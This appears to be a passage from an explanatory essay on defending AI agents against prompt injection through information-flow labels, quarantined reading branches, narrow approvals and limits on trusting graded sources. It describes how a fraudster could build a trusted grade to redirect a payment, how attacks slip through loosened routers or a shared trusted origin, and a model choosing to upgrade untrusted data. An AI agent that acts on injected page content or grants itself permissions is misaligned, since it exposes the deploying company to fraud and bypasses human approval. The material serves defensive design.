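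Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated how labels spread between agents, without using a language model. Teams of five agents carried out tasks of 20 tool calls, some of which introduced a restrictive label. With four such calls, the share of calls carrying the label was about five percentage points higher when every message went through a coordinator than when agents messaged each other directly, because the coordinator picked up the label and passed it on. Dividing the work among more agents reduced the spread, but the number of connections to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents. Giving all the restricted calls to a few agents also reduced the spread. Even the ideal layout lost some usefulness.

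One remedy is to keep untrusted text out of the main agent's context. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, let an agent open a temporary branch, read a page there and bring back only values in a format it fixed beforehand, such as a whole number within a set range. The branch's text is then discarded, and the main agent's label can stay as it was. When APPA blocks an action, it also lists permitted steps that could unblock it. On 20 office scenarios written for the study, an agent running GPT-5.6 Luna completed 88% of the tasks with no successful attacks. The completion rate fell to 56.5% without the branches and to 35% without the suggested steps. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lets a helper agent that does this separate reading use tools as well, because the helper's own label limits what it can do after it has read something untrusted.

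More precise tracking can also help. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs actually affected a tool call and drops the labels of the rest. On one small model, this removed half of the unnecessary labels, and none of 34 attack calls got past an integrity check. But it wrongly dropped a label in 3.9% of episodes, and an attacker who could find those cases could exploit them.

Neither remedy makes untrusted data trusted. Somebody has to decide to raise the data's label, which security researchers call endorsement. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) defines endorsement as allowing selected untrusted data to count as trusted for a defined purpose. An organisation that already grades its sources might want to base that decision on the grades.

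### May a good grade raise a label?

Suppose the manufacturer has earned an A over ten years, and its page announces a new bank account. If the A raised the page's label to trusted, the agent could pay the new account without asking anyone.

The first argument for letting a grade set labels is that an agent can do little otherwise. It can't pay an electricity bill or a new supplier, and under Conflux it can't act on a known supplier's price. A label with two values also puts the manufacturer and the fraudster in the same class, which discards everything the company knows about them.

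Designers already use origin as a coarse grade. *Causality Laundering* (2026) ranks data at five levels, with tool descriptions at the bottom, followed by untrusted tool output such as raw web text, trusted tool output such as a signed response, the user's input, and the developer's instructions at the top. That order reflects a judgement about how far to trust each type of source. *SoK* (2025) goes further and multiplies a score for a tool's trustworthiness by a score for the safety of what it returns. A company's list of approved suppliers also records old judgements about reliability. If those judgements can help authorize a payment, a careful, recent A grade arguably should be able to as well.

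The difference is who can change the judgement, and when. A fraudster can't add a line to the supplier list by publishing a web page, but can improve a grade that depends on published claims. Garbo's record shows how a source can build up trust and then use it to pass off one lie. A grade of A may mean that 99% of a source's reports are true, which helps in deciding what to believe. But that figure covers only past reports, and an attacker chooses what to send next, so a permission has to be safe even for the worst document that could ever qualify for it.

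Building up a good grade is profitable for a fraudster if the fraud brings in more than the grade cost. Suppose the company raises a source's label after 50 accurate claims, and each costs a fraudster £10 to produce. The fraudster spends £500 and can then redirect a £5,000 deposit. Limiting what the company can lose to that source to less than £500 would make the fraud unprofitable, but only if the limit covers all the orders placed before a person next reviews the source. With a limit of £400 per order, the fraudster would profit from two orders. If 100 companies relied on the same public record, each would have to keep its limit below £5. A real fraudster could copy specifications for far less than £10 a claim, so the limits would have to be even lower.

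A grade also describes a source, but an attacker may be someone else using that source's name. *WebMCP-Phalanx* (2026) sorts the tools that websites offer to agents into three tiers and keeps any tool without a verified origin out of the top one. The paper found that this rule doesn't stop an attacker who shares the trusted origin. Similarly, if a grade raised the trade magazine's label, it would also raise the label of the stranger's comment on the magazine's site.

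The case against relying on a grade is stronger for consequential actions. If the A grade is wrong, the company loses its deposit, whereas stopping to ask takes a few minutes of an employee's time. But this doesn't rule out every use of grades in permissions.

### Lowering, checking and limiting

The company could let grades lower a permission but never raise it. The agent would take the more restrictive of the label set by origin and the label suggested by the grade, so an approved supplier with a run of bad reports would lose its automatic payments. Ma and colleagues tried a similar restriction on ROPE's router. Cheaper router models often loosened rules that should have stayed strict, which let up to 5.8% of attacks through. When the software accepted only changes that tightened the rules, no attacks succeeded with any router, but completion with the cheaper routers fell from 20–23% to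 15–18%. Lowering permissions also carries some risk, because a fraudster could plant bad reports about an honest competitor, but the company would then lose a choice of supplier rather than a deposit.

When an agent needs an upgrade, a fixed check or a person can grant a narrow one. *PerMIT* (2026) limits each confirmation to one exact value for one exact tool. An employee who confirms the manufacturer's new account number for the payment tool has not approved the number for other tools, or anything else on the page. APPA's approvals are narrower still, since each covers a single call. The person or program that approves must get evidence from a source the page's author can't influence, such as the telephone number on last year's invoice. Costa and colleagues mention upgrading a document after a program has scanned it for injections, but warn that relying on such detectors could weaken the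 guarantee. A clean scan also wouldn't show that an account number is genuine.

Kravchenko and colleagues report that the planner in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* lets the model choose between upgrading data and asking a person. That could save employees time on small matters, but a model that the page may have influenced should not make that choice for a payment.

Limits can also tighten as the stakes rise, for the same reason that a larger possible loss raises the probability an agent needs before it acts. The purchasing company might combine these ideas as follows:

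| Action | What a good grade may do | What else the agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| Choose which pages to read | Decide | Nothing |
| Put a dealer on a shortlist | Decide | A person who reads the shortlist |
| Place a small order by a refundable method | Permit it | A limit on total losses to each source |
| Pay a large deposit to a recorded account | Help choose between recorded suppliers | An exact match with the supplier records |
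| Pay a large deposit to a new account | Nothing, though a bad grade may block it | Confirmation by telephone, then one person's approval of that account for that payment |

Only the third row lets a grade release money, and the company has decided beforehand how much it can afford to lose there. The last row depends on an employee reading each request before approving it, which is easier if the other rows cover the routine work. The agent can also show the grade with its reasons, which the employee can check before the money is sent: no previous orders, reviews that may share one author, and a refund offer unlike any other dealer's.
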